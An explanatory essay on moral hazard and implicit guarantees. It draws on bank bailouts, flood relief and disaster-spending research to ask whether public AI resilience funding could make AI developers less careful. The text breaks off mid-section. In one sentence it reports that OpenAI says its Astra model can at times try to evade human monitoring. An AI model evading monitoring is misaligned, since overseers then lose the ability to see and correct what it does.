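# Implicit public guarantees and moral hazard: lessons from banks, floods and disaster relief for AI developers

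## What implicit guarantees, moral hazard and public resilience against AI are

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care, or more risk, because someone else will bear part of the loss. A driver who has bought the full damage waiver on a rental car will squeeze into a parking space she would pass up in her own car, because a scratch costs her nothing and the next free space is ten minutes' walk away. The term comes from insurance and sounds worse than it is, since the driver hasn't lied to anyone.

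Suppose a homeowner can spend $1,000 on new wiring that would cut the chance of a $300,000 fire from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected saving is $3,000, so he should rewire. But if an insurer will pay 80 per cent of any damage and never asks about the wiring, his expected saving drops to $600. He doesn't rewire, and the house is twice as likely to burn as it would be with new wiring. To prevent this, insurers inspect houses, charge more for the dangerous ones and leave the owner a share of every loss.

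Governments absorb losses too, sometimes without having promised to. An explicit guarantee rests on a law or contract. A mother who co-signs her son's lease has given one, and the landlord can hold her to it. An implicit guarantee is an expectation, with no law or contract behind it, that the state will cover a loss. The household equivalent is a mother who has signed nothing, but whose son and his landlord both assume she would pay the rent rather than see him evicted. Banking has both kinds. Deposit insurance is a legal promise to repay a bank's customers up to some limit. A bank is "too big to fail" if its collapse would do so much damage that its large creditors expect the state to prevent it. Those creditors have no such promise from the state, but may lend as if they did. A "backstop" is any public commitment or capacity, stated or not, that absorbs losses once private means run out.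 When a backstop is implicit, nobody has agreed to terms, so nobody has charged a premium or inspected the risks.

Charity hazard, a concept close to moral hazard, occurs when people buy less insurance or take fewer precautions because they expect relief after a disaster. For example, a family beside a river might let its flood policy lapse because the government paid to repair its neighbours' homes after the last flood.

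A person or firm can also escape a loss without help from the state. Someone is judgment-proof if he could not pay the damages a court might order, so liability beyond his assets does not deter him. If an uninsured teenager with only $400 wrecks a $90,000 car, the owner can recover at most $400 from him and must bear the rest of the loss. Even a very rich company is judgment-proof if it causes a large enough catastrophe.

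### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm from AI

Public resilience against AI is publicly funded capacity to prevent, contain or recover from harm done by AI systems that already exist. The idea comes from a framework in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which divides the ways of managing AI risk in two. Capability-modifying measures change which AI systems exist and who can access them, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or releasing it to a few users first. Adaptation takes a given AI capability and its spread as fixed and reduces the expected damage. Climate policy has the same division, between cutting emissions and adapting to warming. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language essay by one of the same researchers, gives flood defences as the example of climate adaptation.

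Their case for adaptation starts with the falling cost of training AI. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took at least $4.6 million of computing by one estimate, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 needed. Regulators cannot monitor an ever-growing number of small developers. Users can cheaply remove the safeguards from some models, thieves can steal others, and restrictions that stop terrorists from learning virology also stop students from learning it.

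Bernardi and colleagues picture harm as the end of a chain. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a harmful way, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation works on the last three links. One of their cases is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure such as the power grid, and each kind of measure finds a place in it:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use itself harder or more costly. States can agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders.
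- Defence assumes that the attack comes and lowers the chance that it works. Grid operators can run AI tools that find and patch the flaws in their software.
- Remedy assumes that the power has gone out and limits what follows. Hospitals can keep backup generators.

These examples were offered as an aid to brainstorming, with no claim that any of the measures is worth its cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review advised by experts whom more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated, found little concrete evidence about how well most such measures work against AI in particular. Incident response in cybersecurity is fairly mature, but software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage. The report defines resilience a little more broadly than adaptation, to include anything that helps a society resist, absorb,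 recover from or adapt to shocks. Its examples range from screening orders for synthetic DNA to stockpiling vaccines, and include liability rules and insurance, which economists also use to reduce moral hazard.

One argument for public spending on resilience does not depend on anyone being careless. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident", which holds that in a complex system with tightly coupled parts, some failures will happen however good the safety devices are. AI agents are now entering many such systems. Jackson concludes that a country that manages these accidents well could gain more from AI on balance than a country that reached advanced AI first. If he is right, some harm will occur even when a developer takes every reasonable precaution, and a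 state without defences would suffer it.

### Who pays for AI resilience

Bengio and colleagues write that AI developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks their systems create, and have limited incentive and ability to invest in resilience. Other private parties also underinvest because the benefits of resilience are spread so widely. The sums that Bengio and colleagues list are small. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had given seed grants of up to £200,000 each, up to £4 million in all, for projects to protect societal systems. A joint fund of Microsoft and OpenAI held $2 million. They compare these sums with the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. The comparison shows how small resilience spending is relative to the industry, but nobody has a good estimate of how much resilience would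 be enough.

The claim that developers bear only part of the cost is different from moral hazard. A factory that pollutes a river has too little reason to be careful even if no government ever cleans up, because the people downstream bear the damage. To the extent that Bengio and colleagues are right, AI developers are already in that position. Moral hazard from public resilience would make them even less careful.

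The largest pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI, worth around $130 billion in March 2026 according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In October 2025 the Foundation pledged $25 billion to health and "AI resilience" combined. Taylor (2026), the chair of its board, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across four programmes, including resilience. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, later reported that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. His *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four areas for the money: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Neither he nor Taylor said how much of the $25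 billion will go to each cause, or by what date the Foundation will have spent it.

So these grants come to about half of one per cent of the joint pledge. Some of the money will go to research on making models truthful and controllable, which Bernardi and colleagues would not count as adaptation because it changes the models themselves. The Foundation announced more grants in September 2026, worth over $125 million, but *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes them as funding for scientific datasets, which belongs to the health half. At the start of October, the latest resilience news on the OpenAI Foundation's home page was still Zaremba's essay. Even so, this is a large increase in scale for a body that disbursed about $7.6 million in 2024.

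All of this money is philanthropic, not public. This matters for moral hazard because taxpayers have promised nothing and a donor can stop giving. The fund is also poorly suited to be a backstop, because the Foundation's wealth is largely OpenAI stock. A disaster bad enough to ruin the company would probably ruin the fund too, just when people most needed it.

OpenAI the company has a separate programme, also put at $1 billion. In September 2026 it committed that sum to defenders of water systems, electric grids, local governments, community banks and similar institutions. The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026). Such credit presumably costs OpenAI less than its face value. On the same day the company unveiled Astra,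 a model that OpenAI says can at times try to evade human monitoring, as The Standard's *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported.

Governments have begun to spend as well. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA funds a project to translate old, vulnerable computer code into a safer language, according to Bengio and colleagues. Britain went much further on 24 October 2026, four days before its annual Budget, with a package of roughly £600 million. Of this, £415 million goes to four security programmes, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The AI Security Institute gets £120 million more, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. A new biosecurity initiative gets £165 million, including £100 million for a laboratory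 that will use AI to detect biological threats. The remaining £130 million goes to cyber defence. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to UA.News' *UK government announces £600 million to protect against AI threats*.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) argued that managing these risks "gives investors and innovators confidence to build here" and will speed up adoption. More AI activity is thus one of the declared aims of the spending. That is a good aim, and it doesn't show whether the builders will be careless. But it bears directly on moral hazard, because it means the government expects public protection to change how private firms behave.

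### Paying for a loss and shrinking it

The state can help with losses in two ways. It can pay after a loss, as it does when it bails out a bank or sends cheques to flooded households. This changes who bears the damage but doesn't reduce it. Or it can provide defences that prevent or limit the damage, such as a levee, a fire brigade or a laboratory that spots outbreaks early.

Either can make people less careful. The homeowner with the bad wiring may put off the repair because an insurer will pay for the fire, or because the fire station next door keeps fires on his street small. In the second case, though, the town has gained protection, and economists call the share of that gain lost to carelessness the offset. If a new fire station should save ten houses a year, but residents grow careless enough to burn three more, the offset is 30 per cent and the station still saves seven. The residual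 loss is the harm that remains after public defences and relief, which somebody still has to bear.

The framework of Bernardi and colleagues puts both forms in its third category, remedies. For an attack on infrastructure, it lists compensation schemes alongside backup power and rapid repair plans. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives insurance or compensation for victims of an email scam as its example of a remedy. Compensation is a payment, whereas backup power is a defence, even though it starts up only after the attack has succeeded.

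By this test, nearly all the AI resilience money of 2026 goes to defences. The four British security programmes and the Foundation's four areas pay for laboratories, software, research and testing, and none is a fund for victims or for failing AI companies. Levees may therefore be their closest precedent, and bank bailouts a more distant one.

Public resilience of this kind might lead AI developers to take less care than they otherwise would. Evidence on this kind of effect comes from banks whose creditors expected a rescue and from property owners who could count on subsidised flood insurance, disaster relief or a seawall. In both fields, researchers have tried to measure how much private behaviour changed. A developer could respond in the same way only if it expects to bear some of the harm from its systems and public spending reduces that amount. How much it bears now depends on its liability,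 its reputation, its customers and whether governments already implicitly guarantee AI firms, a possibility that recent proposals on rescue and liability have made less hypothetical. Governments can build defences without worrying much about how developers will respond if the effect is small, but if it is large, they would need to charge for the protection, attach conditions to it or leave some losses uncovered.

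## How a guarantee arises without a promise and changes risk-taking

Even if a government sincerely announces that it will never rescue anyone, people may not believe it. It makes the announcement before the loss but decides whether to pay afterwards, when refusing would do the most harm.

### Why people disbelieve a refusal to rescue

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott supposed that society would be better off if nobody built on a certain flood plain, but that dams and levees would be worth their cost once houses stood there. If people knew that the government would never build levees, they would live somewhere else. But they know that it will if enough of them move in. So unless a law forbids it, they build houses there, and the US Army Corps of Engineers then builds the levees.

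Suppose 100 families would each gain $20,000 from living by a river, floods would do $80,000 of damage to each house, and a $5 million levee would prevent all of it. Before anyone builds, the best outcome is an empty flood plain, because the families' total gain of $2 million is less than either the flood damage or the cost of the levee. After they have built, the levee prevents $8 million of damage for $5 million, so any sensible official would approve it. The families foresee this and build, so each gains $20,000 and taxpayers lose $5 million. If the government could bind itself to refuse the levee, each family would face a net loss of $60,000 and stay away.

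Economists call this time inconsistency: the best plan made in advance is no longer the best plan when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott showed why with a two-period model, in which people act first, the government sets its policy second, and people guess that policy when they act. In the flood case, the best policy set in advance satisfies

(effect of the levee on welfare, given the houses) + (effect of the expected levee on building) × (effect of building on welfare) = 0.

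An official who decides after the houses are built drops the second term, because she can no longer change how many people built. Her choice matches the best advance plan only if expectations don't affect building, or if building doesn't affect welfare. Kydland and Prescott stress that she weighs every future consequence of her decision, so she is not short-sighted. But she has no reason to count the effect that people's forecast of her decision has already had. Any ability to predict the government's response, even a partial one, is enough to distort people's choices.

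States do sometimes keep promises they have reason to break, as in Kydland and Prescott's other example. Once someone has invented a new product, society would gain if the government cancelled the patent and let everyone copy it. Few people seriously propose this, because they see that it would discourage the next inventor. But a patent also has an owner who will go to court to defend it. Few people have a similar stake in defending a refusal to rescue flood victims, and television coverage of the victims adds to the pressure to help.

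Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should often follow rules instead of doing what looks best at each moment. For floods, the simplest rule would be "no flood relief, period", in the words of the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, but a rule can also set in advance what kinds of help will follow each kind of flood. Either rule holds only if the legislature is willing to leave it unchanged right after a flood.

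The economist James Buchanan described a similar problem in his 1975 essay "The Samaritan's Dilemma". Its simplest form is a game with two steps. The son from the earlier example, whose mother has signed nothing but might pay his rent, moves first by either saving his wages for the rent or spending them. If he spends them, his mother decides whether to pay. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

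| Son's choice | Mother's reply | Son's payoff | Mother's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves for the rent | No help needed | 2 | 4 |
| Spends his wages | Pays the rent | 3 | 2 |
| Spends his wages | Lets the landlord evict him | 0 | 1 |

We solve the game by starting with her choice, which comes last. If he has spent his wages, she gets 2 by paying and 1 by letting the landlord evict him, so she pays. He knows this, so he spends, because spending gets him 3 and saving gets him 2. She ends up with 2, when she would have had 4 if he had saved. If he believed that she would refuse to pay, he would expect 0 from spending and 2 from saving, so he would save. She may well say that she'll refuse, but he knows she will want to pay when the eviction notice arrives.

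The result depends on how much she cares about him, because her threat is empty only if she is too kind to carry it out. If watching the eviction gave her a payoff of 3, she would let it happen, and he would save. Buchanan's point was partly moral. According to an essay in ProMarket, an online economics magazine, he was also writing about individual responsibility and what he called strategic courage, which here means the mother's willingness to refuse her son now, though it pains her, so that he behaves better later.

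*Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* rejects the word "dilemma". Once the Samaritan is altruistic enough, the game ends where Buchanan said it would, but no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. That holds in the table too, since the son can't do better than 3. But if the payoffs are in money, the mother could offer her son 1.5 on condition that he saves. He would then have 3.5 and she 2.5, so both would gain. The paper's argument also doesn't carry over well to a government, which pays for its rescues with money from taxpayers who are not playing the game.

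### Why officials prefer relief to preparedness

Another reason for elected officials to pay after a disaster is that voters notice. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with the vote for the president's party in American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning, and controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

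Healy and Malhotra found that when relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or about one vote for every $27,000 of relief. They detected no gain from preparedness spending. Voters seemed to reward direct payments to individuals but not relief for collective needs like clearing debris. The study was observational, and counties that had favoured the president's party in the previous election received more relief, but the results held up after controlling for that earlier vote.

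They also estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. The next project would probably prevent somewhat less than the average past one, but it could prevent far less and still be worth funding. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief covered about 11 cents of each dollar of damage in the three years before the 1988 election, and 59 cents in the three years before the 2004 election. A family that looked at this record in 2004 had good reason to expect help after a flood, although no law had promised to cover any particular share of its losses.

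It is less clear that voters want things this way. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. When asked to choose, 69 per cent put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent put relief first. Respondents also considered imaginary governors seeking re-election, and were told that those who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programmes to do so. More spending on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much support as more spending on relief. In real referendums, voters approved 9 of 11 measures on disaster preparedness (82 per cent), against 75 per cent of comparable measures on all subjects.

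Both findings can be true if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation, since relief follows an event that is already in the news. Their survey removed this difference in publicity by telling people whether each governor had increased spending on prevention or on relief. If they are right, voters aren't to blame for the shortage of levees, but officials still have the same incentive to favor relief, because they win votes for the help that people see, which comes after the disaster. Kydland and Prescott's argument doesn't depend on careless voters, because their official built the levee even though she wanted only what was best for society.

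### A bank whose creditors expect a rescue

Bank regulation also suffers from time inconsistency, and Money and Banking's primer *Time Consistency* uses it as an example. A minister who promised not to rescue banks may find that letting one fail would stop firms from paying their staff. If creditors expect him to give in, they lend on different terms, which changes the incentives of the bank's owners.

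Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and owes 90, so its owners' stake is 10. Over the coming year, it can follow a safe plan that turns the assets into 104, or a risky plan that turns them into 120 or 80 with equal odds. The risky plan yields 100 on average, so the safe plan is better for everyone taken together. For simplicity, assume that creditors want no interest and will lend as long as they expect to get 90 back, and that the owners have limited liability. If the bank fails, the owners lose their stake but don't have to cover its remaining debt.

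Suppose first that the state guarantees the creditors. They lend in return for 90 whatever the bank does, because they will be repaid either way. Under the safe plan the owners keep 104 − 90 = 14. Under the risky plan they keep 30 if things go well and nothing if things go badly, an average of 15, so they choose the risky plan. The state has an even chance of paying the missing 10, so it expects to lose 5. The owners gain only 1 of that 5, and the other 4 is lost because the risky plan returns 4 less on average than the safe one.

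Without the guarantee, creditors who can see that the bank has chosen the risky plan demand 100 in the good year, because they will get only 80 in the bad year and need to average 90. The owners then keep 20 in the good year and nothing in the bad year, an average of 10. The safe plan would still leave them 14, so they choose it. Even without regulation, the higher repayment that creditors demand deters the owners from taking the risk, and the guarantee had removed that deterrent.

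This depends on creditors being able to see the bank's plan. If they can't, the bank could promise safety, owe them only 90, and then gamble, because its owners would expect 15 from the gamble and 14 from the safe plan. Creditors would expect this and demand 100 from the start. But a bank that owes 100 has even more reason to gamble, because its owners expect 10 from the risky plan and only 4 from the safe one. So a bank that nobody can watch gambles with or without a guarantee. Without one, its owners bear the expected loss of 5 through a higher price of borrowing, and with one, the state bears it. Guarantees therefore do the most damage where creditors would otherwise have been watching the bank.

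An implicit guarantee also leaves creditors guessing. Let p be the chance, as creditors see it, that the state will pay them in full if the bank fails. For the risky plan they will then demand

(100 + 80p) / (1 + p).

The price equals 100 when creditors expect no rescue and 90 when they are certain of one. The owners gain from gambling only if the price falls below 92, which happens when p, the probability creditors give to a rescue, is more than two-thirds. Below that, the owners stick to the safe plan, even if creditors still think a rescue quite likely. The exact threshold comes from the invented numbers, but the general point is useful to governments. A minister in this example can restore caution by creating enough doubt about a rescue, without having to convince creditors that he will never pay.

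### The guarantee as a put option

The value of such a guarantee is roughly the size of the temptation to take more risk. Merton (1977), in *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees*, treated the guarantee as a put option, a right to sell something at a price fixed in advance. A farmer with the right to sell his wheat at $6 a bushel doesn't need it when the market pays $8, but the right is worth $2 a bushel when the market pays $4.

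A bank whose creditors have a guarantee can in effect sell its assets to the state for 90, the amount it owes. This option is worth nothing if the assets are worth 120, and 10 if they are worth 80. Its average value is 5 under the risky plan, which equals the state's expected loss, and zero under the safe plan.

Real assets can end the year at any value, and the advantage of Merton's view is that finance already had a formula for such cases. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had shown how to price an option from the value and volatility of the asset underneath it. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* has since applied Merton's approach to stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuers promise to redeem at a fixed value. For a bank with assets A and guaranteed debt D, counted at today's value, the guarantee costs

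D × N(h₂) − A × N(h₁), where h₁ = [ln(D/A) − s²/2] / s and h₂ = h₁ + s.

Here s is the standard deviation of possible swings in the assets over the life of the guarantee, and N(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable falls below x.

With assets of 100, debt of 90 and asset volatility, s, of 10 per cent, the guarantee is worth about 0.7. If s doubles to 20 per cent, the guarantee is worth about 3.6, five times as much, although the assets are worth no more than before. If s stays at 10 per cent and the bank borrows 95 instead, the guarantee is worth about 1.9. A longer guarantee is also worth more, because the assets have more time to change in value. Owners who pay nothing for their guarantee can therefore make it more valuable by choosing riskier assets or by borrowing more against the same assets. William Sharpe's *Bank Capital Adequacy, Deposit Insurance and Security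 Values, Part I* (1978) shows that more asset risk, at an unchanged asset value, makes the bank's shares more valuable and increases what the insurer may have to pay.

Borrowing also matters in the two-plan example. If the bank owed 85, its owners would expect 19 from the safe plan and 17.5 from the risky one. They would choose the safe plan even with a full guarantee, because they would have more of their own money to lose. At a debt of 88 the plans tie, so in this case 2 more of the owners' money is enough to remove the incentive to choose the risky plan.

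Fegatelli (2010), in *The Misconception of the Option Value of Deposit Insurance*, objected to how later economists used Merton's idea. He argued that Merton had priced part of an option that the owners already have through limited liability, the right to walk away from a bank that is worth less than it owes. The example supports this. When the assets fall to 80, the owners avoid paying the missing 10 with or without a state guarantee. The 15 they expect from gambling already includes this benefit, so adding 5 for the guarantee would count it twice. The state's promise changes who bears the shortfall and whether anyone charges for it. Without the promise, creditors charge for the risk. A public insurer could do the same, and a fee of 5 for the risky plan would cut the owners' gain from 15 to 10 and bring them back to the safe plan. With an implicit guarantee, nobody charges for the risk.

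### Future profits as a brake

The discussion so far has covered only one year of profits. If a bank fails, its owners also lose the profits they could expect in later years, so they have a reason to be careful even when its creditors are fully guaranteed.

If the owners lose the bank whenever it fails, even though the state pays the creditors, they also risk losing its future profits, F. The safe plan is then worth 14 + F to them, and the risky plan is worth 15 + F/2, because the bank survives only half the time. The safe plan is better for them when F is more than 2. If F is 3, for example, gambling gains the owners 1 this year but loses them an expected 1.5 in future profits.

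The economist Michael Keeley used this idea in 1990 to explain why American banks had become riskier. When regulation shielded banks from competition, their charters, or licences to do business, were valuable, and owners did not want to lose them. More competition made charters less valuable, so owners had less reason to avoid risk. If he was right, the same guarantee can be fairly harmless in a protected industry and costly in a competitive one. Failing banks would also be the most worrying, because a bank with no future profits to protect has every reason to gamble what it has left.

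How much the prospect of losing future profit, F, discourages risk also depends on whom the state rescues. If the state pays the creditors but takes the bank from its owners, the owners lose F. If it props up the whole firm, they may keep it. If owners expect to keep the bank after half of all failures, the risky plan is worth 15 + ¾F, and they choose the safe plan only if F is more than 4. If they expect always to keep the bank, they will not choose the safe plan, however large F is.

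But Tito Cordella and Eduardo Levy Yeyati worked out in 2003 how an expected rescue can also make owners more careful. A bank can fail through its own fault or because of a slump that would ruin even a careful bank. If owners can rely on the state to help in a slump, the bank is likely to last longer, so its future is worth more and they have more to lose from a gamble of their own.

For instance, suppose that future profits would be 3, but there is a 40 per cent chance that a slump will wipe out the bank before it earns them. The profits are then worth only 1.8 to the owners today, which is below 2, so the owners gamble. If the state makes clear that it will save banks from slumps but will not save the owners of a bank that ruined itself, the expected profits go back up to 3 and the owners choose the safe plan. The rescue policy then makes the bank safer, but only if officials can tell the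 two kinds of failure apart and owners believe that officials will act on the difference during a crisis.

### When rescue comes only if many fail together

A second difficulty with rescuing banks only in a slump is that banks partly control how badly a slump hurts them. They can lend to the same property developers as their rivals, or rely on the same short-term loans. If the state helps only when many banks are in trouble, each bank has a reason to take the same risks as the others, so that they get into trouble together.

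On the flood plain, too, each family's best choice depends on what it thinks the others will do. If a flood would do $80,000 of damage to each house, a $5 million levee is worth building for 63 houses but not for 62. A family that builds alone will therefore be flooded, but it will get a levee if 99 others build there too.

*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) models banking with this kind of threshold. Banks can take on more short-term debt, which lets them invest more but leaves them exposed if a shock forces them to find new money. In a crisis the central bank can cut interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper for everyone, including those who don't need help. The cut is a hidden transfer from savers to banks, and the transfer grows with the amount that banks need to borrow. The other harms are roughly the same however many banks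 are in trouble. Cheap money finances bad projects throughout the economy, and the central bank loses credibility, which encourages the risks that lead to the next crisis. Accepting these fixed harms isn't worthwhile to save a few banks, but it may be to save most of the banking system.

Two banks like the one above are enough to show what follows. Suppose that the state pays creditors only if both banks fail in the same year, because one healthy bank could take over the business of the other. Creditors can see each bank's plan. A bank that gambles can make the same bet as its rival, so that they succeed or fail together, or it can make a separate bet with its own even odds. To keep to the effect of the rescue, ignore future profits. The owners of a bank then expect:

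| Bank's plan | If the other bank is safe | If the other bank gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 14 | 14 |
| Same bet as the other bank | 10 | 15 |
| Separate bet | 10 | 13.3 |

A bank that gambles alone gets no rescue, so creditors charge interest that reflects the full risk and its owners expect only 10. If a rival also gambles but makes a separate bet, the rival will have failed in only half the cases where the bank fails. Creditors therefore expect a rescue half the time, less than the two-thirds needed to make gambling worthwhile. If both banks make the same bet, then if one fails, both do. Creditors lend as though they had a firm guarantee, and the owners expect 15 from gambling.

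Each bank does what it expects the other to do, so it is stable for both to be safe or for both to make the same bet. Farhi and Tirole found the same pattern in their model. When everyone expects the central bank to be tough, banks keep enough cash to get through a shock, and the central bank has no need to cut rates. But banks keep no cash if everyone expects it to be soft, and a drastic cut then becomes its best choice. The model allows both outcomes and doesn't determine which will occur.

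In Farhi and Tirole's model, banks that can choose how closely their risks move together choose the highest possible correlation. Finance theory normally predicts the opposite, because a firm does best if it is healthy when others are in trouble. A rescue that comes only in a general crisis reverses this incentive.

In Farhi and Tirole's model, splitting up banks that are "too big to fail" does no good, because a hundred small banks with the same exposure would force the central bank to intervene just as ten large ones would. They recommend limiting short-term debt and having supervisors look at the risks of all banks together as well as at each bank alone. If regulation is costly, they would confine it to the institutions that the authorities would be most tempted to rescue.

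A bank also has a reason to stay safe when its rival gambles, because if the rival fails, the surviving bank may be able to buy it cheaply. Farhi and Tirole credit this point to Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer. If the bargain is worth K in the example, a safe bank facing a rival that gambles expects 14 + K/2, against 15 from making the same bet, so it stays safe if K is more than 2. Acharya and Yorulmazer also suggested that governments should subsidise healthy banks to take over failed ones. After a crash, this works much like a bailout, but the prospect of the subsidy encourages banks to take different risks from one another. The incentive to stay safe and buy a failed rival is weaker in Farhi and Tirole's own model, where a failed bank cannot do without its existing managers and a healthy bank is no better placed than any outside investor to refinance it.

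During the financial crisis, investors seem to have expected the government to rescue the financial sector as a whole. Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016), in *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, compared the price of insuring against a crash in individual bank shares with the price of insuring against a crash in the whole sector. The gap was four times as large in the crisis as in 2003–2007, and they attribute much of the increase to an expected guarantee for the sector. Prices alone can't show whether banks took more risk because of this guarantee.

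The severity of the problem depends on how much the authorities care about the people a bank failure would hurt. Farhi and Tirole include the banks' owners, the companies that borrow from them and the workers at both. If the authorities care little enough about these people, everyone knows they can refuse to help, so banks have reason to prepare for a crisis themselves. The market can come to expect a wider range of rescues when banks are larger and more influential or when a crisis is more severe. Firms in this model that foresee a worse shock may therefore borrow more and keep less cash, because they are more certain that the state will step in. In most models of corporate finance, they would borrow less and keep more.

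## What rescue expectations did to bank risk-taking

In theory, creditors who expect a rescue lend to a bank at too low an interest rate, and its owners respond by taking more risk. Economists have mostly tested these two predictions separately, and both are hard to test. They can observe what a bank pays to borrow, but not what it would pay if nobody expected a rescue. And since governments rescue banks that are already in trouble, rescued banks would look riskier than others even if no banker had expected help.

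### Measuring the discount on borrowing

Lenders charge a bank more than they charge the safest borrowers, and the difference, called the spread, pays them for the risk that the bank will default. Economists measure spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A spread that is 30 basis points lower saves a bank that owes $1 trillion about $3 billion a year.

The simplest way to estimate the subsidy is to compare the spreads of large and small banks. In its April 2014 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF compared the bonds of "systemically important" banks, whose failure would destabilize the financial system, with those of other banks. From 2003 to 2013, the systemically important banks paid about 25 basis points less in advanced economies and 125 less in emerging ones. But in the United States they paid more than other banks for most of the decade, which some people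 took as proof that the subsidy was negligible.

The IMF considered this comparison misleading. Large American banks had borrowed more against each dollar of their own money, so lenders had good reason to charge them more. The large banks paid less than other banks that had borrowed about as heavily. The comparison can also overstate the subsidy, because a large bank that spreads its loans over many industries and regions may be safer, and then its discount isn't a subsidy. Moral hazard can hide part of the discount, because if a bank gambles when its creditors expect a rescue, its bonds become riskier and its spread goes back up.

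The IMF put more trust in a method that uses credit default swaps, which are insurance against a borrower's failure to pay. The method assumes that when the state rescues a bank, creditors get their money back but shareholders lose everything. The share price therefore reflects the chance that the bank fails, while the swap price reflects the chance that creditors lose money when it does. The IMF used share prices to estimate what each swap would cost if nobody expected a rescue, then subtracted the actual cost. In advanced economies, the difference averaged about 30 basis points from 2005 to 2013 and reached about 60 in 2009.

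The gap also moved as one would expect in 2008. For American investment banks, it grew after the authorities supported the sale of the failing bank Bear Stearns in March, and fell to zero in the month after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September. But swaps trade actively only for the largest banks, and their prices are unreliable in a panic. Governments also saved some shareholders during the crisis, for example at Lloyds and the Royal Bank of Scotland. If shareholders had thought this possible, share prices would understate the risk of failure, and the method would understate the subsidy.

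A third way to estimate the subsidy uses credit ratings. Rating agencies rate how sound a bank would be on its own and how likely the government is to support it. Economists estimate how much the expected support raises the bank's overall rating, and then how much less a borrower with the higher rating usually pays to borrow. *Quantifying Structural Subsidy Values for Systemically Important Financial Institutions*, which used a large worldwide sample, put the saving at 60 basis points at the end of 2007, before the worst of the crisis. Agencies base their judgments on past rescues, so they are slow to notice when policy changes.

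The IMF's estimates for each region were:

| Region | Discount in 2013, in basis points | Yearly value to its global banks, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | at least about 15 | $15–70 billion |
| Japan | 25–60 | $25–110 billion |
| United Kingdom | 20–60 | $20–110 billion |
| Euro area | 60–90 | up to $90–300 billion |

The dollar figures were calculated by applying the discount to everything the banks owe, including insured deposits, which already have a legal guarantee. The figures may therefore overstate the value of the implicit guarantee. Even so, the bottom of each range is billions of dollars a year.

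### Whether creditors still charge for risk

For moral hazard, the size of the discount matters less than whether a bank still pays more to borrow when it takes more risk. If lenders gave every large bank a discount of 30 basis points but still charged more for each additional risk, the banks' owners would have about as much reason to be careful as before.

Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2016), in *The End of Market Discipline?*, looked for that extra charge in the prices of unsecured American bonds from 1990 to 2012. Most financial firms paid higher spreads when they became riskier, but the largest did not. Large companies outside finance did pay more, so size alone does not explain the difference. Anginer (2014) told the US Senate's banking committee that the advantage of being too big to fail had averaged about 30 basis points, or $30 billion a year, and that in 2009 it had exceeded 100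 basis points and was worth more than $150 billion.

When Acharya and colleagues extended the data to 2020, they found that this difference between large and small firms had disappeared after 2012, once the United States had begun implementing the Dodd-Frank Act, its main financial reform after the crisis. This is good evidence that creditors had started to pay attention to risk again. But most of those years were calm for American banks, so they show little about how creditors would price the debt of a large bank in trouble.

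### How far the expectation has fallen since 2008

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, estimated the expectation itself. A creditor loses money only if the bank becomes insolvent and no rescue comes. Leaving aside the other things that a spread pays for,

spread = (chance of insolvency) × (share of the loan lost) × (chance of no rescue).

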